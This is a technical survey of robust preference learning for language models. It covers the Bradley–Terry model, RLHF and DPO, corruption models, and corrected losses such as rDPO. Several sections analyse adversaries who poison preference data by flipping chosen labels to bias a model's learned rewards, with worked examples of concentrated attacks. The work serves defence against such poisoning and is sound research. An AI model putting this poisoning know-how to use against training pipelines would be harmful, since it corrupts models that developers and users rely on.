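# Learning from corrupted preference labels: robust DPO, robust RLHF and their guarantees

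## How models learn from pairwise preferences

In preference learning, a developer takes a language model that already follows instructions, collects pairs of responses to the same prompts, asks people or another model to pick the better response in each pair, and trains the language model towards those picks. Some picks are wrong because annotators misread or guess, and anyone able to edit the dataset can reverse labels on purpose. Robust preference learning studies how to train well despite these wrong labels. Its methods mostly modify two standard procedures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a model of the judges' preferences and then trains the language model to score well under it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the judgements directly. Both start from the same statistical model of how annotators choose.

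### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as better. The response labeled better is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$, so a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) generates both responses, and human labelers choose between them.

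The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, a single number for how good it is, and that the annotator picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any real number into a probability, mapping 0 to one half and large positive numbers to values near 1. The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, however many are collected.

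Suppose the better response has a reward 1 higher than the worse one. Then the annotator picks it with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and picks the worse response the other 27% of the time. This happens even if the annotator is honest and records every choice correctly, because choices in this model are noisy, and they are noisier when the two rewards are closer.

| Reward gap | Probability of picking the better response | Labels for the worse response, per 1,000 |
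|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 378 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 269 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 119 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 7 |

These minority labels are part of the model, and a learner needs them to estimate the gap. The split of 731 to 269 is the only evidence that the gap is about 1, since $\log(731/269) \approx 1$. If a cleaning procedure deleted all 269, the remaining labels would be unanimous, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Corruption, by contrast, means that a label was reversed at random after the annotator chose, or that an adversary altered the record.

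Noise in uncorrupted labels also limits how often any model can agree with them. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$ over comparisons, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. If half the comparisons have a reward gap of 1 and half have a gap of 3, the limit is about 84%.

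Real preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators pick response A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the model, each of these rates implies a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and annotators should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no assignment of rewards reproduces all three rates, even though the majority choices give a consistent order. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit the model exactly when, for every three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. Where this condition fails, a larger network does not help. When searching for bad labels, this matters because a correct label can look improbable under a fitted model that is wrong.

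### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

RLHF proceeds in two stages. The developer first fits a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, usually the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights. The fit maximizes the likelihood of the observed labels under the Bradley–Terry model, or equivalently minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

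Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss for one comparison is near zero when the reward model scores the labelled winner far above the loser, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when it scores the loser higher.

The second stage trains the policy. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and training seeks the policy that maximizes

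$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses unlike any in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

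This problem has an exact solution if the policy may be any distribution whatever:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is small, small errors in the reward can change these probabilities substantially. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses that are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 1 makes the higher-reward response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. An error of 0.2 in the estimated gap changes those odds by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

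### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets round this by turning the formula inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so when one subtracts the reward of one from the reward of the other, as the Bradley–Terry model requires, $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out. What remains involves only policies. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. Its implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and DPO minimizes the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in the role of $r_\phi$:

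$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The difference inside $\sigma$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which the policy's log-odds for $y_w$ over $y_l$ exceed the reference's. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling.

Wrong labels do damage because the gradient of the loss gives more weight to a comparison when its label contradicts the policy's current ranking. Each comparison raises the log-probability of its labelled winner and lowers that of its loser, with weight $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$. If the policy already favours A over B by an implicit reward of 3, a label for A has weight 0.05 and a label for B has weight 0.95, about twenty times as much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true gap is also 3, honest annotators choose A about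 twenty times as often as B, so the updates from the two labels cancel on average and the policy stays at the correct gap. Extra labels for B, from error or attack, get the larger weight and shift this balance towards B.

DPO can also go wrong when the labels are clean. Its derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives them probabilities in the proportions $e^\theta : e^{-\theta} : 1$. Most comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses. The first wins more often, so DPO increases $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second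 response, the best of the three. Average reward falls from 2 at $\theta = 0$ to about 1.88 at $\theta = 0.5$.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at the reference policy instead. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy moves the log-odds between two responses by 2 in favour of the better one. If the reference favoured the worse one by 3, the optimal policy still favours it by 1. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only where the reference is good enough to exclude such cases. But $Z(x)$ cancels without that condition, and the RLHF optimum also favours the worse response here, so the result challenges a common interpretation of the loss more than it challenges the algebra. A low DPO loss is evidence that the policy favours the winners more than the reference did, but the policy may still rank the losers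 higher.

### Log-linear policies and feature differences

For a general neural network the DPO loss is non-convex, and proofs about where training ends up are hard to come by. Most theorems therefore concern log-linear policies:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y')\big)}.$$

The feature map $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights to learn. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes a language model in these terms by taking $\psi$ to be the output of the model without its last layer and $\theta$ to be the weights of that layer. The theory then covers training the last layer while all the layers beneath it are frozen.

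The denominator is another normalizing constant, and it cancels for the same reason as $Z(x)$. It is a sum over all responses to $x$, so it has the same value for $y_w$ and $y_l$, and the difference of their log-probabilities is just $\theta^\top v$, where

$$v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$$

is the feature difference of the comparison. As Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write it, the loss on one comparison becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\theta^\top v - b)\big)$, with $b = \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)$ a number fixed before training starts.

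This is logistic regression with $v$ as the input. A reward model that is linear in the features leads to the same regression without the offset $b$, so results about rewards and results about DPO often share their mathematics. Reversing a label only changes the signs of $v$ and $b$. In the log-linear setting of *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), the DPO loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point and a guaranteed minimum curvature. The proofs rely on this property, which ensures that a parameter with nearly the lowest loss lies near the best parameter.

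### Coverage and the suboptimality gap

The curvature of the loss depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Suppose the two features are accuracy and length, and both responses in every pair have the same length. The second entry of $v$ is then always zero, so the weight on length disappears from the loss and any value fits equally well. A policy whose responses vary in length will still depend on that weight, even though the data don't determine it.

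Coverage makes this precise through the matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[v v^\top]$, the average over comparisons. For a direction $u$ in feature space, $u^\top \Sigma u$ is the mean squared size of the feature differences along $u$. If it is 0.25 for accuracy and 0.0025 for length, then, other things equal, the weight on length needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same precision. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, work with several versions of the requirement. Uniform coverage demands that $u^\top\Sigma u$ stay above a fixed positive level for every unit vector $u$. Their weaker condition bounds the relative condition number

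$$\alpha = \sup_u \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{\mathrm{target}}\,u}{u^\top \Sigma_{\mathrm{data}}\,u},$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the same matrix computed with responses from the policy one wants to compete with. Thin data on length is harmless by this standard if the target policy hardly varies length either. Mandal and colleagues also use a condition on the target policy's average feature vector alone, which neither implies nor follows from the bound on $\alpha$ in any simple way.

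Other authors define coverage by probabilities instead of features, as the largest ratio $\pi'(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ between the policy of interest and the one that produced the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) bounds this ratio by $\exp(2\|\theta-\theta'\|)$ for log-linear policies. The bound grows from about 7 at a parameter distance of 1 to about 400 at a distance of 3.

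The quantity that most of the guarantees limit is the suboptimality gap. Let $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r^*(x,y)]$ be the average true reward of a policy's responses. The gap of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy or some other target. A policy that matches the target on half of all prompts and gives a response worse by 1 on the other half has a gap of 0.5. The KL penalty has no place in this measure, although Chowdhury and colleagues take as their $\pi^*$ the policy that is optimal with the penalty included.

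For log-linear DPO with clean labels and good coverage, the proven gap is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, multiplied by factors that depend on coverage, $\beta$ and the slope of the logistic function. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Corrupted labels can widen it further.

A small gap is a stronger result than agreement with held-out labels. Wills and colleagues point out that a DPO policy can shift the probability ratio of two responses in the right direction while both lose probability to a third text that no annotator compared.

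### Theorems, injected errors and audits

Claims about robustness rest on very different kinds of evidence. A theorem covers every dataset and attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried. It gives no guarantee for a network that is not log-linear or a dataset without coverage, and its constants may be too large for the bound to be informative at realistic sizes.

In experiments with injected errors, researchers train actual language models and know exactly which labels are false. Chowdhury and colleagues had a GPT-2 model write film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept 12,000 pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and reversed labels at random with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO had a mean reward of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with noisy ones. The reversed labels clearly caused the drop. But because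 the classifier's score determined every clean label, the data included no honest disagreement between human annotators, and the only errors were the random reversals the experimenters had added.

Audits examine genuine labels from people or models, usually by having someone judge the pairs again. Only audits provide evidence of how many labels in real datasets are wrong and what kinds of errors occur. These errors are hard to identify because the true reward is hidden. Two independent annotators who both follow the Bradley–Terry model will disagree 39% of the time ($2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27$) on a pair whose rewards differ by 1, without either making a mistake.

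## How corrupted labels are modelled

Every guarantee in robust preference learning assumes a corruption model, a rule for how the labels in the training data may differ from the ones annotators chose. The weakest models flip labels at random, regardless of their content. The strongest allow an attacker to read the whole dataset and rewrite the part where changes do the most harm. A guarantee against such an attacker also covers random flips, but not the reverse, so two theorems that assume the same percentage of bad labels can provide very different protection.

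### Random flips

In the simplest model, an independent coin toss reverses each label with the same probability $\eta$, which is below one half. If annotators prefer A to B with probability $p$, the dataset records a preference for A with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p.$$

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the learner knows $\eta$, though in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Research on image classifiers often lets the error rate depend on the true class, so that cats are mislabelled as dogs more often than dogs as cats. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that class-dependent error rates add nothing for comparisons, because swapping the two responses swaps the label. That holds if the order of the responses is arbitrary, but not if annotators tend to pick whichever response appears first, because the errors then depend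 on the order.

Liang and colleagues also prove that uncorrected DPO fits $\tilde p$ instead of $p$. With $\eta = 0.2$ and a reward gap of 1, the observed preference rate is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.73 \approx 0.64$, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.57 under the Bradley–Terry model.

| True gap | Observed rate at η = 0.2 | Gap from an uncorrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
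| 2 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.36 |

At $\eta = 0.2$, small gaps shrink to about $1-2\eta = 0.6$ of their true size. Large gaps shrink proportionally more, because the observed rate cannot exceed 0.8 and the fitted gap therefore cannot exceed $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

The uneven shrinkage can change a ranking even though each compared pair keeps its correct winner. Suppose one unit of accuracy is worth 5, one unit of length is worth 0.5, and every comparison varies only one of them, by one unit. A response that is one unit more accurate and six units shorter than its rival is better by $5 - 3 = 2$. Under the fitted values of 1.36 for accuracy and 0.30 for length, it scores about 0.4 lower than its rival.

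Random flips also make the labels violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1, B's exceeds C's by 1, and $\eta = 0.2$. The fitted gaps for A over B and B over C are then 0.57 each, which add up to 1.14, but direct comparisons of A with C give 0.99. In principle, one can determine $\eta$ from the size of this mismatch, but only if the clean preferences fit the model exactly.

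### Flip rates that vary between comparisons

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the constant flip rate with a separate rate $\eta_i$ for each comparison $i$, so that $\tilde p_i = (1-\eta_i)\,p_i + \eta_i\,(1-p_i)$. A constant rate implies that annotators are as likely to make a mistake on two long technical answers as on two short jokes. They model $\eta_i$ by logistic regression on the average length of the responses, the difference in length, the responses' probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards under the current policy. Swapping the responses leaves all these features unchanged.

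A varying rate can exceed one half on some comparisons even when the average is low. At $\eta_i = 0.6$, a response that is better by 1 wins only 45% of the recorded comparisons, so it appears slightly worse than the other response.

The added realism makes the model harder to estimate. An observed preference rate of 0.64 fits a reward gap of 1 with 20% flips, but it also fits a gap of 0.57 with no flips, or a gap of 2 with 32% flips. Collecting more labels for the same pair does not show which explanation is correct. The learner must assume how flip rates depend on the features, and if that assumption is wrong, it will mistake some of the label errors for real preferences.

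Errors can also follow a pattern that looks like a coherent preference. In the robotics experiments in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) simulate short-sighted annotators who compare two clips of a robot's movement but discount the earlier steps. These annotators err only when the early and late steps favour different clips, but in those cases they can err every time. All their labels fit a reward function that wrongly gives the earlier steps less weight.

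### A sparse shift in the reward gap

For their theory, Bukharin and colleagues put the corruption inside the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that the first response in comparison $i$ wins becomes

$$\sigma\big(r^*(x_i,y_{1,i}) - r^*(x_i,y_{2,i}) + \delta_i\big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is zero for all but $s$ comparisons. The non-zero shifts may be arbitrary numbers up to some fixed size, and nothing requires them to be random.

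A shift can change the outcome more than a flip can. If the first response is better by 1, a shift of $-3$ leaves it with a 12% chance of winning, whereas reversing every label for that pair leaves it with 27%, because the labels that favoured the second response are reversed too. But the shift acts before the annotator chooses, so an adversary in this model cannot see the label before deciding whether to change it. The model therefore can't be placed exactly in a single ranking by strength. Its guarantee also requires $s$ to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it does not cover corruption of a fixed share of comparisons, even 1%.

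### Huber contamination

Huber contamination, which dates from 1964, drops all assumptions about what a bad label looks like. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, apply it to preference labels by drawing each one independently from

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G_i + \varepsilon\,B_i,$$

where $G_i$ is the annotator's true distribution over the two labels and $B_i$ is any other distribution over them. Choosing $B_i$ to be $G_i$ with the two labels exchanged gives back random flips with $\eta = \varepsilon$.

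Corruption does the most damage when $B_i$ always favours the worse response. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a true gap of 1, the better response then wins with probability $0.8 \times 0.73 \approx 0.58$, which corresponds to a gap of 0.34. Any true gap below about 0.51 changes sign. Random flips at the same rate never change which response wins the majority of comparisons.

The adversary controls a random subset of the labels and chooses the bad distributions without seeing any labels.

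### Strong contamination

The strong contamination model removes both restrictions. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines an adversary who inspects all $n$ clean samples and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with arbitrary points. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) uses a version limited to labels, in which the adversary can change up to $\varepsilon n$ labels after seeing the dataset.

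If annotators compare the same two responses 1,000 times and the reward gap is 1, about 731 labels favour the better response. At a corruption level of 20%, a Huber adversary controls the labels of 200 randomly chosen comparisons. About 54 of those labels already favour the worse response, so the adversary gains nothing from controlling them. An adversary who can see the labels instead changes 200 that favour the better response.

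| Corruption at 20% | Labels left for the better response | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 731 | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 639 | 0.57 |
| Huber, worst case | 585 | 0.34 |
| Strong, labels only | 531 | 0.12 |

The difference grows when the adversary can concentrate its changes. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 for each of ten prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05. If the adversary makes all 500 of its changes on one prompt, the better response there keeps 231 of 1,000 votes, and the apparent gap falls from 1 to $-1.2$. Huber contamination of individual labels at the same $\varepsilon$ would lower that gap to about 0.82.

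Mandal and colleagues call their assumption Huber contamination, but they define strong contamination, in which an attacker inspects the data and then modifies up to an $\varepsilon$ share of the records, both labels and features. Their guarantees therefore cover more than the name suggests. They also cover true Huber contamination if $\varepsilon$ is raised slightly, because the number of bad labels in that model is random and can exceed an $\varepsilon$ share. For 10,000 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it would be about 2,000, give or take 40.

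An adversary who can change the responses as well as the labels has more power where the data covers a feature thinly. Suppose the feature is length, and the mean squared difference in length between the two responses in a pair is 0.0025. Over 9,900 clean comparisons, the squared differences add up to about 25. If the adversary replaces another 100 comparisons with pairs that differ in length by 1, those pairs add 100 to the sum and so supply four fifths of the dataset's information about length. A label-only adversary can only relabel the existing pairs. Zhou and colleagues accordingly describe the label-only setting as easier when they compare their bounds with those of Mandal's group.

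When random flips and an adversary both corrupt a dataset, the adversary does more damage if it acts after the flips. Some privacy schemes flip labels deliberately so that no single label exposes an annotator's opinion. Suppose such a scheme flips 20% of labels ($\eta = 0.2$) and an adversary then lowers the recorded preference rate by 0.1. The learner corrects for the flips by dividing by $1 - 2\eta = 0.6$, which enlarges the adversary's change to 0.17. If the adversary acts before the privacy scheme, the flips shrink its change to 0.06 and the correction only restores it to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues find the same factor of $1/(1-2\eta)$ in their bounds for RLHF and DPO.

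### Budgets of chosen flips

Some work limits the number of corrupted labels instead of their fraction. Yang and colleagues let an attacker choose any set of at most $K$ comparisons and reverse their labels. Since a label has only two values, this is label-only strong contamination with $K = \varepsilon n$. However, they measure error differently, comparing the attacked policy with the policy that DPO would have learned from the clean dataset, so sampling error in that dataset is not counted.

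For log-linear policies, flipping a comparison with feature difference $v$ changes its contribution to the DPO gradient from $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$ to $\beta\sigma(z)v$, where $z$ is the difference in implicit reward. The change is $\beta v$ regardless of the current parameters. Training moves against the gradient, so each flip pushes the parameters along $-v$. Random flips together push against the average of $v$, which weakens the preferences already in the data. An attacker can choose which comparisons to flip so that their combined push is in the direction it wants.

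In a set of 1,000 pairs that differ only in length, annotators who do not care about length choose each response half the time. Random flips leave the split at about 500 to 500. An attacker who reverses 200 of the shorter response's wins changes the split to 700 to 300 and creates a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer response. Random flips generally shrink rewards towards zero, but flips chosen by an attacker can shift them in any direction that the feature differences span.

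In online learning, comparisons arrive one at a time, and the learner's earlier estimates influence which responses it compares next. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow at most $C$ flips over $T$ rounds. Their adversary is strong because it sees the chosen pair and the true label in each round before deciding whether to flip the label. Studies with numerical rewards must choose whether to limit the number of altered rewards or the total size of the alterations, but here the two limits are the same because every flip has size 1.

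Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use the same kind of budget for sequences of actions. Each episode produces one sequence, and an annotator compares it once with a fixed reference, so the learner cannot ask for the same judgement again to expose a flip. The limit of $C$ flips applies to every possible run, not just to the average. (In their notation $K$ is the number of episodes.)

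Unlike an attacker with a finished dataset, an online adversary cannot see future comparisons, but its early flips may influence which data the learner collects later, so neither model is a special case of the other. With a fixed budget $C$, corruption becomes rarer as training goes on, since 100 flips are 1% of 10,000 rounds but 0.01% of a million. If the adversary instead controls a constant share of the rounds, $C$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$.

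### Why an error remains with unlimited data

If labels are flipped at random at a known rate $\eta$, the learner can recover the clean probability $p$ from the corrupted probability $\tilde p$ as $p = (\tilde p - \eta)/(1-2\eta)$. It needs more comparisons than it would with clean labels, but the error still goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. If an adversary controls a constant share of the data, no method can bring the error to zero, however many comparisons it uses.

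Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, so annotators choose A 62% of the time. A Huber adversary whose labels almost always favour B can lower the recorded rate to exactly 50%. If B's reward is 0.5 higher instead, an adversary favouring A can raise the rate to 50%. The two datasets then have the same distribution, so collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. Any estimate of the gap must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. However a policy divides its responses between A and B, its average reward is also at least 0.25 below the best possible in one of the two cases.

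The general argument uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the distributions of clean comparisons under two different rewards. If their distance is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, there are noise distributions $N$ and $N'$ such that

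$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon N = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon N'.$$

The adversary constructs the corruptions by adding to each reward's distribution the probability mass that the other has in excess, so the learner sees the same mixture under both rewards. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than order $\varepsilon$ for the mean of a Gaussian, even under Huber contamination. If the learner knows only that the variance is bounded, the unavoidable error rises to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

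An adversary who can replace clean data, not just add to it, can make two distributions indistinguishable at up to about twice the distance, because it can move each one by $\varepsilon$ towards a point halfway between them. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it can bring true rates of 70% and 30% to 50%, so it can hide a gap of 0.85.

When both rewards apply to the same set of pairs, the total variation distance is the average of $|p - p'|$ over those pairs. Contamination that strikes each label independently, as in the definition from *SquareχPO*, can make the two rewards indistinguishable only if $p$ and $p'$ are close on every pair, whereas an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt needs them to be close only on average. If 1% of the comparisons concern one subject, two rewards that differ only on that subject are at most 0.01 apart in total variation, however strongly they disagree about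 it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the adversary can rewrite all of those comparisons, which leaves no reliable evidence about the subject in the dataset.

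## Theorems on random flips: corrected and symmetric losses

A learner who knows the rate $\eta$ of random flips can undo their effect on average, because simple arithmetic recovers the clean preference rate from the recorded one. In DPO, however, most pairs have only one label, so they have no recorded rate to correct, and the correction has to be made in the loss.

Let $z$ be the margin of a comparison, which is the implicit reward of its labelled winner minus that of its labelled loser, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the DPO loss. Reversing the label changes the margin to $-z$ and adds $z$ to the loss, so $\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + z$.

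### Conservative DPO

In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which treats every label as if it were wrong with probability $\eta$:

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(z) + \eta\,\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + \eta z.$$

This is label smoothing, a standard remedy for overfitting in classification. The right-hand side is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty of $\eta$ per unit of margin.

When labels are randomly flipped, conservative DPO's penalty moves the fitted reward gap further from the true one. With a flip rate of $\eta = 0.2$ and a true gap of 1, the recorded preference rate is 0.64 and ordinary DPO fits a gap of 0.57. Conservative DPO in effect flips another 20% of the recorded labels, which lowers the rate to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.64 \approx 0.58$ and the fitted gap to 0.34.

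Conservative DPO does limit memorization. A large network can adjust the margin of each training pair almost separately, and when each pair has one label, ordinary DPO keeps raising every margin, including those of pairs with flipped labels. Conservative DPO stops raising a margin at $z = \log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, where the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the label's loss term.

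### The rDPO loss

Chowdhury and colleagues instead look for a loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over the flips equals the clean DPO loss. If the annotator's choice has margin $z$, the learner receives a comparison with margin $z$ with probability $1-\eta$ and one with margin $-z$ with probability $\eta$. The requirement therefore gives two linear equations, one for each choice the annotator could have made:

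$$(1-\eta)\,\hat\ell(z) + \eta\,\hat\ell(-z) = \ell(z), \qquad (1-\eta)\,\hat\ell(-z) + \eta\,\hat\ell(z) = \ell(-z).$$

Solving them gives the loss of robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\hat\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(z) - \eta\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\eta} = \ell(z) - \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,z.$$

Substituting this formula back into the first equation proves that the loss is unbiased. The coefficient of $\ell(z)$ becomes $\big((1-\eta)^2 - \eta^2\big)/(1-2\eta) = 1$, and the two terms in $\ell(-z)$ cancel. The argument holds for any $\ell$, so the same correction works for an RLHF reward model or any other pairwise loss. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) instead derives an unbiased DPO loss by working out the policy that ordinary DPO reaches on noisy labels and then how to correct it.

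At a margin of 1, the clean loss is 0.313. With a flip rate of $\eta = 0.2$, the rDPO loss is $-0.020$ if the label is correct and 1.647 if it is flipped. The average is $0.8 \times (-0.020) + 0.2 \times 1.647 = 0.313$, equal to the clean loss. Conservative DPO gives 0.51 and 1.11, which average to 0.63.

The three methods also weight each comparison differently in the gradient. DPO uses the weight $\sigma(-z)$, conservative DPO subtracts $\eta$ from it, and rDPO adds $\eta/(1-2\eta)$ to it. The margin $z$ is negative when the label contradicts the policy. At $\eta = 0.2$ the weights are as follows.

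| Margin of the labelled winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

rDPO gives every label more weight than DPO does, including the flipped ones. Where the policy settles depends on how much more weight a label gets when it contradicts the policy than when it agrees. At a margin of 3, the ratio of these weights is 20 under DPO but only 3.4 under rDPO. If the true gap is also 3, the better response is marked as preferred in 77% of the recorded labels and the worse one in 23%, which is also a ratio of 3.4. The rDPO updates therefore cancel, and the policy stays at the true gap.

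### A loss with no floor

The ordinary DPO loss is never negative, but the rDPO loss on a single comparison has no lower bound. As the margin grows, $\ell(z)$ vanishes and the linear term remains. At $\eta = 0.2$, the loss is about $-3.3$ at a margin of 10 and $-10$ at a margin of 30, and the gradient weight never drops below 0.33, however large the margin.

Even with many labels per pair, the rDPO loss for a pair has a finite minimum only if the recorded preference rate lies strictly between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. If nine out of ten annotators pick the same response and $\eta$ is set to 0.2, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A pair with one label has a recorded rate of 100%, so a network flexible enough to treat every pair separately can lower the loss without limit by fitting every label, including the flipped ones, with ever larger margins. In a log-linear policy, the pairs share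 a few parameters, and Chowdhury and colleagues also assume a bound on the size of those parameters. A large model has no such built-in limits, so it must rely on early stopping, regularization, or similarities between pairs that slow memorization.

Overestimating $\eta$ causes the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2, which it says cover most annotation noise. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and the true gap is 1. Setting $\eta$ to 0.05 gives a fitted gap of 0.64, setting it to 0.3 gives 1.71, and the loss has no minimum for any setting above 0.36.

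The variance of the loss also increases with $\eta$. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance is bounded before division by $1-2\eta$. After the division, the standard deviation at a margin of 1 is 0.67 for $\eta = 0.2$ and 2.4 for $\eta = 0.4$.

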